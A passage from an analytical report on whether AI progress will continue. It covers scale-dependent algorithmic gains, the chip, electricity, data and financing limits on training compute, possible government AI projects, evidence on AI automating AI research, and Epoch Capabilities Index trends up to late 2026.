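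### Do better methods depend on more compute?

That result assumes that methods would improve just as quickly if compute grew more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to doubt this assumption. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain.

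Most of the missing efficiency seemed to come from methods that help more as compute grows. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. At a fairly high loss, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating that trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch, even with the poorer balance of model size and training data that developers used before Chinchilla. Correcting that balance multiplied efficiency by another 3.7.

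In all, they could account for a gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. Those two changes produced 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For someone who still trained models with 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the decade's gain might be only about 20 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if a single invention becomes more valuable every year as computers grow, its rising value can be mistaken for a steady stream of new inventions.

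The experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million weights, and the total depends on extrapolating far beyond them. They also leave out reinforcement learning and everything since 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale, so it assumed that they don't. Nobody has settled the question for the largest current models.

If most of the gains from better methods do depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would slow progress both directly and by slowing improvements in methods. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and methods, as a result, also improved only 1.5-fold, the reducible error would fall by 4% a year with the exponent of −0.05, compared with 13% when compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold.

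Researchers would also find it harder to discover a method as important as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new method can look unimpressive in small experiments, or even do worse than the old one, and still outperform it at a much larger scale. Rivalry could lead states to fund large experiments that no company would risk, though all of them might fail.

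## How long can chips, power, data and money keep growing?

Experiments on that scale need chips, electricity, training data and money. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It expected electricity and chips to be the tightest limits, and it left open whether anyone would pay for that growth. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the forecast's figure for 2030 at 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about 14,000 times the training compute of GPT-4.

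So far the hardware has kept up. Grok 3, the largest known model in early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If training runs grew fourfold a year from there, the largest would take about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations by July 2026. Colossus 2, which has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100 chips, could do 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days if it ran at 40% of its theoretical speed. From that level, growth of only 2.6-fold a year would reach the forecast's end point by the end of 2030. But developers may not have trained anything that large yet, because they also need chips for research and for serving customers.

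### Chips

Stewart reports that the computing power AI companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the world's total AI computing power. This is possible because frontier developers probably use less than half of that total, according to Epoch AI, so they can still take a larger share. But suppose the largest training run uses 5% of the total. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the total grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 100% after 4.3 years. Growth in training compute would have to slow to the pace of chip production well before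 then, since nobody can stop all other uses of AI to train one model.

The supply of chips also depends on very few companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the leading American AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Buying computers from elsewhere doesn't remove this dependence. According to the economics newsletter Apricitas, the computers Mexico assembles for the American AI boom mostly contain Taiwanese chips.

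Memory is currently the tightest part of the supply. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, describes this memory as an increasingly binding constraint. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of it, along with about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader class of memory it belongs to. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and equip, so a shortage in 2026 can't end quickly even if buyers pay much more.

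Developers were already short of computing power in the spring. Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity, Fitzgerald reports.

### Electricity and buildings

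According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year), and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold). Computing capacity has grown faster mostly because chips do about 40% more work each year for the same electricity.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected, from a slower trend, that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts (GW). New York City uses 5.7 GW on average. Companies can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, but Berg and Ho cite an earlier estimate that power plants of more than 3 GW take about five years to build. A company that wants that much power by 2029 therefore has to draw on existing plants, install many smaller gas turbines or spread the work over several places instead of waiting for one big new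 plant.

Construction plans suggest a modest slowdown at the largest sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed the sites that would set future records for computing capacity. After Colossus 2, the next record would be set in October 2027 by a Google site with the capacity of 2 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028, below the figure of about 5.2 million that the trend since 2024 would give by then. Epoch AI's database covers only 44% of the world's AI computing power, so a larger site may be missing from it. Companies can also train one model across several data centres, so the size of any single site matters less.

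Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Berg and Ho estimate that gas plants for a 7.4 GW data centre would cost about $8 billion. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the full cost of a data centre at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, which would be up to $370 billion for 7.4 GW. Developers could therefore pay several times the normal price for electricity without raising their total costs much. The difficulty is getting the power plants and grid connections in time.

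### Text and its substitutes

Bengio and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, and some developers already train on nearly that much. Chinchilla's balance of about 20 tokens for each weight shows how quickly a developer can outgrow this supply. By the 6ND rule, a model with that balance needs

D = √(20C/6)

tokens, where C is its training compute. A run of 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would need 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, a hundred times the stock. In fact 10<sup>13</sup> tokens is the right amount for a run of only 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which developers passed before 2025.

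Developers can keep making models larger without adding text, but the returns shrink. With training text fixed at 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, the corrected scaling law gives a loss of at least 1.853, however large the model is. That is only slightly below the 1.863 it predicts for a model trained with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute and as much text as it needs. The shortage of text alone would therefore limit pretraining to a level not far beyond today's largest models, regardless of computing power. Repeating the same text a few times helps somewhat, with less benefit each time.

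Other kinds of data are far more plentiful. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates of up to 10<sup>15</sup> tokens from images, 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> from video and perhaps 10<sup>17</sup> a year from sensors in everyday devices. Much of this may do little to help a model reason, since a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph of text. Developers would first have to find better ways to train models on it.

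Models can also produce their own training data. In mathematics and programming, developers can train the next model on solutions that earlier models wrote and a computer checked. This supply grows with computing power. The method works much less well where no computer can check the answer, as in writing history or judging a business plan. A shortage of human text could therefore leave AI improving quickly at checkable tasks while it levelled off at others. Nobody can reliably predict when such a shortage would begin. Bengio and colleagues think data can keep growing until about 2030, but that the supply after that is unclear.

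### Money

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that capital spending by Amazon, Google's owner Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while cash from their operations had grown about 23% a year. If both trends continued, spending would exceed cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

Between July and September, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, leaving the four companies about $27 billion short for the quarter. They remain very profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over the years it is in use. But to keep increasing their spending at this rate, they will have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

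The Bank of England warned in November that the companies building the largest AI data centres would issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The Bank described AI finance as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

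The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI companies' borrowing. In July, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that these companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November, the Bank thought their borrowing might be large enough to push up interest rates worldwide. Some private lenders had also become choosier about data-centre deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

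Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) makes the best case that money won't run out soon. It examines nearly $50 billion of debt that finances computing power for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced the plan. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make those chips, promised to cover most of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but demanded 8.5% on the unprotected debt, which would also be repaid last.

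The Bank of England worries about the same promises that persuade investors to lend. If AI revenue disappoints, Anthropic's financial problems will spread to Broadcom, and lenders may then refuse to fund similar projects. Funding can therefore look plentiful until shortly before it becomes scarce.

Forecasters expect growth in spending to slow sharply. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If that is right, computing power will soon grow only about as fast as the amount of computing power a dollar buys.

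But analysts have recently underestimated capital spending. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion. Oracle, however, expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to United Daily News.

### Why a spending ceiling arrives quickly

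Suppose a country spends a share s of its national income on AI and that share multiplies by g each year. After t years the share is s·g<sup>t</sup>. It reaches a ceiling S when

t = ln(S/s)/ln(g).

If spending starts at 2% of national income and doubles every year, it reaches 10% after ln(5)/ln(2) = 2.3 years.

American AI spending is currently somewhere between 0.8% and a little over 2% of GDP. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI data centres, chips and networks took about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. This figure is approximate because it relies partly on counting all growth in computer spending above its pre-2023 trend as AI spending. The four largest companies' planned investment for 2026 is a little over 2% of GDP, but they spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI.

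| Yearly growth of the share | From 0.8% to 10% | From 2% to 10% | From 2% to 20% | From 2% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 4.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 2 times | 3.6 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |

Nobody knows the largest share of national income that a country could spend on AI. The United States spent roughly 40% of its national income on the Second World War at the peak, and a government that expected to lose everything might go that far again. But if spending doubles every year, a ceiling of 40% allows only two more years of growth than a ceiling of 10%, because each doubling of the ceiling adds one year.

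Reaching the ceiling on spending would probably slow progress rather than stop it, because each dollar would keep buying more computing power. Progress might not slow at all if AI made the economy grow much faster, which would raise the ceiling in dollars.

### Which limit comes first?

| Input | Latest growth | Nearest constraint | When it probably binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New computing power grows 2.5-fold a year | High-bandwidth memory, then factories for advanced chips | Already in 2026, and probably until at least 2028 |
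| Electricity | The largest site's power grows 2.3-fold a year | Power plants and grid connections for sites above 3 GW | 2028 to 2030 |
| Data | Text must grow 2.2-fold a year to match fivefold growth in compute | About 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of good public text | Already for text alone; unclear after 2030 with substitutes |
| Money | Capital spending grows about 70% a year | Lenders' willingness to cover what company cash can't | 2027 to 2030 |

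The dates are rough judgements. A shortage also doesn't have to stop growth. Chips are scarce now, but their supply still more than doubles each year. Money looks most likely to cause the next large slowdown, because spending has already outgrown the companies' cash. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research.

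### What could governments add?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. NASA took about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo programme. Berg and Ho convert these shares to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year at today's GDP. AI investment in the United States has already reached Apollo's share of the economy, and nearly all of the money is private. Adding a programme of Apollo's size to what companies spend now would roughly double the total on Juniewicz's measure, which is the same as one year's growth if spending is doubling every year.

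Berg and Ho estimated that a US national AI project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and train a model with 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than on the existing trend. They assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years and pool the country's AI chips for a single training run of 100 days.

Much of that gain comes from pooling. They expected American companies to spend about as much on AI hardware anyway, and estimate that pooling alone would make the largest project four or five times bigger and allow it to happen about a year sooner. But a government can pool these resources only once, and doing so would end the competition among American developers.

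No such project had begun by December 2026. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is about 2% of what a modern Apollo program would spend in one year, and Hyperion will have about a seventh of the chips that Berg and Ho imagined in January 2028. If a government started in 2027 and needed the two and a half years they allowed, it would finish around mid-2029.

Public money and legal powers would help most with delays that governments control. A government can issue permits faster and open public land to construction. The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders for turbines and other equipment ahead of everyone else's. American officials used that law over 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Washington can also ensure demand by agreeing to buy AI services for years, or guarantee loans as Broadcom did. A loan guarantee costs little unless the borrower defaults,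 so Washington could support far more investment than it pays for.

Spending increases the supply of chips much more slowly. If memory makers are running their factories at full capacity, an extra $100 billion mostly raises prices and determines which buyers get the chips. New factories need specialised machines and experienced engineers, who are also scarce. Berg and Ho add that developers test a new training method at several smaller scales before a very large run, and these tests have to happen one after another. This may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than OpenAI expected.

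### When rivalry takes inputs away

American export controls shift chips from Chinese buyers to others. While chips are scarce, this hardly slows frontier AI development, because American companies will buy whatever Nvidia can't sell to China. The controls set China back considerably. In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei has to find a scarce part from fewer sellers. The world may end up with less useful computing power, because China spends heavily on copying factories that already exist elsewhere and gets less efficient chips from them.

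The controls could also slow American companies in the longer run, if China falls further behind and they have less reason to hurry. China can also retaliate. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, metals that some semiconductors need, and it suspended the ban a year later. A short ban does little damage because chipmakers use small amounts and can hold stocks, but a long one would force them to find new suppliers at higher cost.

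The worst case is the loss of Taiwan's chip factories, whatever the cause. Berg and Ho say a conflict over Taiwan might keep a national project from getting its chips, even though the same conflict would make a government keener to have such a project. Existing data centres would keep working, but fast growth depends on new chips. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a year without new chips would leave it at 40% of what it would otherwise have been. Factories elsewhere would replace part of the loss, but building enough to replace the rest would take years.

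## Can AI that does AI research offset diminishing returns?

If new chips run short, developers can get more from the ones they have by finding better training methods. But better methods tend to get harder to find, so a team of fixed size improves them more and more slowly. AI can now do part of this research, and better AI can do more of it. This feedback loop could offset some or all of the diminishing returns.

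### When would progress speed itself up?

In the economists' equation for research, technology at level A grows at the rate δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>. L is research effort, λ is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and AI that is twice as good supplies twice as much effort. L then grows in step with A, so the growth rate varies as

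A<sup>λ−β</sup>.

If λ is larger than β, the extra effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.07, each time A doubles, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4 instead, the growth rate falls by the same factor and each doubling takes about 7% more time. The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take if the first takes a year.

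| Who does the research | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed team of people | 41% longer | 75 years |
| AI, with λ = 0.4 | 7% longer | 14 years |
| AI, with λ = 0.5 | The same | 10 years |
| AI, with λ = 0.6 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |

For a plateau, the gap between the first two rows matters more than whether the loop is strong enough to speed up, which is the focus of most public debate. If AI can do all the research, it gets through ten doublings about five times as fast as the fixed team, even when the loop is too weak to speed up.

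In the last row, the doublings shrink so steadily that an infinite number of them would fit into 15 years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI keeps speeding up its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as computing power and staff. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months, so real progress would be slower than the formula predicts long before the 15 years were up.

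### What could hold the loop back?

Researchers usually test a training method by training models with it, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments and training that never directly became part of a product.

Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If AI doubles the amount of thinking while computing power for experiments stays fixed, effort rises by only 41%. With λ at 0.6, the growth rate then varies as A<sup>0.3−0.5</sup>, so each doubling of A takes 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less time. If every new idea needs its own experiment, and AI can't find ways to test ideas with less computing power, more thinking eventually adds nothing, and progress slows as much as it does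 with the fixed team.

Nobody knows how far thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham's team, which Whitfill and Wu later joined, calls the findings inconclusive. One reason for pessimism is that small experiments may miss the most valuable methods. The transformer's advantage over older networks, for example, grew with scale.

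The tasks AI is bad at can also limit progress. If training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI works through the improvements it is suited to, then slows down again.

More copies of an AI may not help much either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reviews experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. He finds that extra agents speed up work on many problems, but that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly. In the equation, this would mean a low λ. On the other side, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about ten thousand of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that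 a version of the equations for fluid flow can break down. But nobody has reported how far a hundred agents would have got, which would be better evidence about λ than the success itself.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the figure's accuracy depends on those models' judgement. According to Naam, the company's graph shows Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90% of the tasks and completing none autonomously.

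Naam reports that OpenAI found that, without human help, its models finished 86% of real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent and nobody corrected them, a chain of ten such tasks would succeed 22% of the time, and full automation would require much longer chains.

Coding output has grown much faster. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argues that each researcher therefore gets more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

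Cunningham and colleagues looked at the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with new models and found mixed results on benchmarks of AI research. Recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable result, but the models solved few complex debugging problems.

It is less clear whether AI is worse at having ideas or at carrying them out. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies on this. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI's research ideas got high ratings compared with people's. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses both in AI's judgement about what to try and in how it carried out the work.

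Even where AI does good work, people may still have to check it, and that can become the bottleneck. Gusev and Bernal Neira set agents to work on optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks the agents had produced so much that the researchers expected a full review to take months, though they found no major scientific error in the part they checked.

### Has progress sped up at Anthropic?

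The most direct evidence on the whole loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave them access to information including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of its training efficiency and records of how much computing power it used. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

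METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

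Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, because they answered with little thought and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

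The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. But some growth rates had recently risen again, so METR may have underestimated the speed-up.

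Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. In the same statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed so far.

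The loop may not be able to sustain itself, even if the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, and some critics of the report thought this growth was driving the company's progress, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR's finding is partly compatible with that view. Steady growth in computing power can't explain why progress sped up, but progress might still slow if that growth stopped.

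### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength by multiplying three quantities. If the product is more than 1, progress speeds up even when outside inputs stay fixed.

They consider three quantities. The first is how much research effort improves methods, which they set to 1 because training efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much improved methods raise the models' capabilities. They estimate that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much those gains in capability raise research productivity. To sustain an acceleration, a 4.5-point gain would have to roughly double research productivity, which means raising it by at least 15% per point.

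They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that the true figure has been about 9% a point since the launch of coding agents, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. They add that the figure has been rising. But OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders grew a hundredfold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing faster than threefold a year, in which case each unit of effort is achieving less and the loop is weaker than they calculate. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

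Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each gain in AI's ability speeds up research by less than the one before and takes more computing power and money to achieve. He assumes that these patterns will continue, and he thinks only a major conceptual breakthrough would produce runaway progress. He doesn't think making AI fully autonomous would be enough, because autonomous researchers would face the same diminishing returns.

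Naam puts the strength at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.6 for Cunningham's team, if both measure it the same way. With β = 0.5 and outside inputs fixed, each doubling would take 32–37% longer than the last on Naam's figures and 15% longer on the team's. Both estimates imply that AI progress would slow down if computing power stopped growing, and Naam's implies that AI's help would make little difference.

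Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes other writers on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support Naam. They found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before, and their own model suggests that ideas in AI are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, since both reward great persistence in working through many fairly easy discoveries that people have missed.

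METR's report also weakens one of Naam's supporting arguments, that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The report came out two months after he wrote and included models the public had not seen. It doesn't refute his point about diminishing returns, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a large speed-up while computing power and budgets grow.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes an argument similar to Patel's. In a post for OpenAI, he recalls that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a new model, with a lower pretraining loss, suddenly began to solve them one after another. He thinks AI could conceivably produce "a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. He accepts that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that its researchers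 have often missed simple ideas for years.

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. METR, by contrast, guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, or AI may help less with pretraining than with the later stages of training, which benchmark scores also reflect. Pachocki's avalanche would require AI to become good at a part of the research where he says it has only recently begun to contribute meaningful designs.

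### Would progress still need rivalry?

If AI greatly sped up AI research, continued progress would depend less on states trying to outdo each other. Suppose the rivalry ended, AI budgets stopped growing, and the computing power available for training rose only 1.5-fold a year. The middle estimate is that better methods have been equivalent to tripling computing power each year. If AI doubled the pace of those improvements, they would be equivalent to a ninefold increase a year, and effective compute, which counts both sources of growth, would rise 13.5-fold a year. That is almost as fast as the 15-fold annual growth developers have been getting with much larger budgets each year.

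Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to build even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the leading developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though outside investors still finance much of their spending.

If the loop is weak, or runs short of computing power for experiments, progress will still depend on inputs that grow every year. Rivalry could then matter once companies reach the limit of what investors will lend them. The evidence up to the end of 2026 fits this case better. AI was speeding up research considerably, at least at Anthropic, but probably not enough to sustain the pace of progress on a fixed supply of computing power.

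Belief in a strong loop could also intensify the rivalry, for the reason Shulman and Armstrong gave, even if the loop turned out to be weak.

However, automated research can't raise a hard limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no researcher, human or AI, can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Where such limits exist, a strong feedback loop in AI research would only make AI reach them sooner.

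## Was AI progress slowing or speeding up at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, the best AI systems were improving faster than before on tasks whose results are easy to check. They were also getting better at messier work, but much less reliably. Since 2022, people had said several times that AI had reached a limit. They had usually noticed a real weakness, but the best systems kept improving.

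### Four times AI seemed to hit a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The language models of the time made up facts and failed at simple reasoning, and he doubted that larger versions would fix this. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which took far more computing power to train and was much more capable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says his essay was about the limits of pure scaling and credits much of the recent improvement to tools that models use, such as code interpreters. This defence is reasonable for the years since 2024, but GPT-4 owed a great deal to scaling.

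In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other reports described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Progress had slowed for a while. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), the record rose only from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 129 for GPT-4o in May 2024, a gain smaller than the margin of error. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months before the reports, and by December 2024 its o1 model had raised the record to 143.

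OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was expensive to run, and OpenAI's reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming. Yet it scored 138, two points above the trend for models that don't reason in steps. It looked disappointing mainly because o1 had come out ten weeks earlier and scored five points higher.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Many users had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but its score of 150 was only 2.5 points above the best model from June. In the New Yorker, Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. But GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4. OpenAI had released so many models in between that no single step looked large. The next 24 points took 15 months, about half as long as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

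Two months after GPT-5's release, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come mostly without larger training runs. They took this as a sign that developers had more good techniques left to find, and thought further improvement was more likely than a plateau.

The people who thought in 2024 and 2025 that AI had reached a limit were judging AI as a whole by one method or one release. That doesn't mean the next such warning will be wrong too. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a weakness measured in one model is evidence about that model on that date. Since 2019, newer models have overcome such weaknesses within months, but Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that this trend could stop.

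### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can cover the whole period since 2023, because models went from failing the harder ones to nearly perfect scores. Epoch AI gets around this by estimating a capability, C, for each model, along with a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for each benchmark. The expected score is roughly

1/(1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Each step is the same gain in capability, but the first adds 38 percentage points to the score and the last adds only 10. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so harder benchmarks can distinguish between models that get nearly full marks on easier ones.

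Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and its zero point is arbitrary. The table compares some of the leading models with straight-line trends. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 belong to the trend for models that don't reason step by step, and the others belong to the trend for reasoning models.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend at that date |
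|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 | 136 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

The record rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 a year since. Epoch AI fitted the trend lines to models released up to June 2026, so their close match to those models is unsurprising. Claude Fable 5.2 is a better test because it came out later. It scored six points above the trend, a level the trend would have reached about five months later. Its score was at the top of the 164 to 174 range that Epoch AI's method gave a 90% chance of containing the next record. That suggests progress may have sped up again, though Stewart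 cautions that it is one data point.

Records also arrive unevenly. Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026 contain no new record after Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a gap that could have looked like a short plateau. But by mid-October two models had reached 169.

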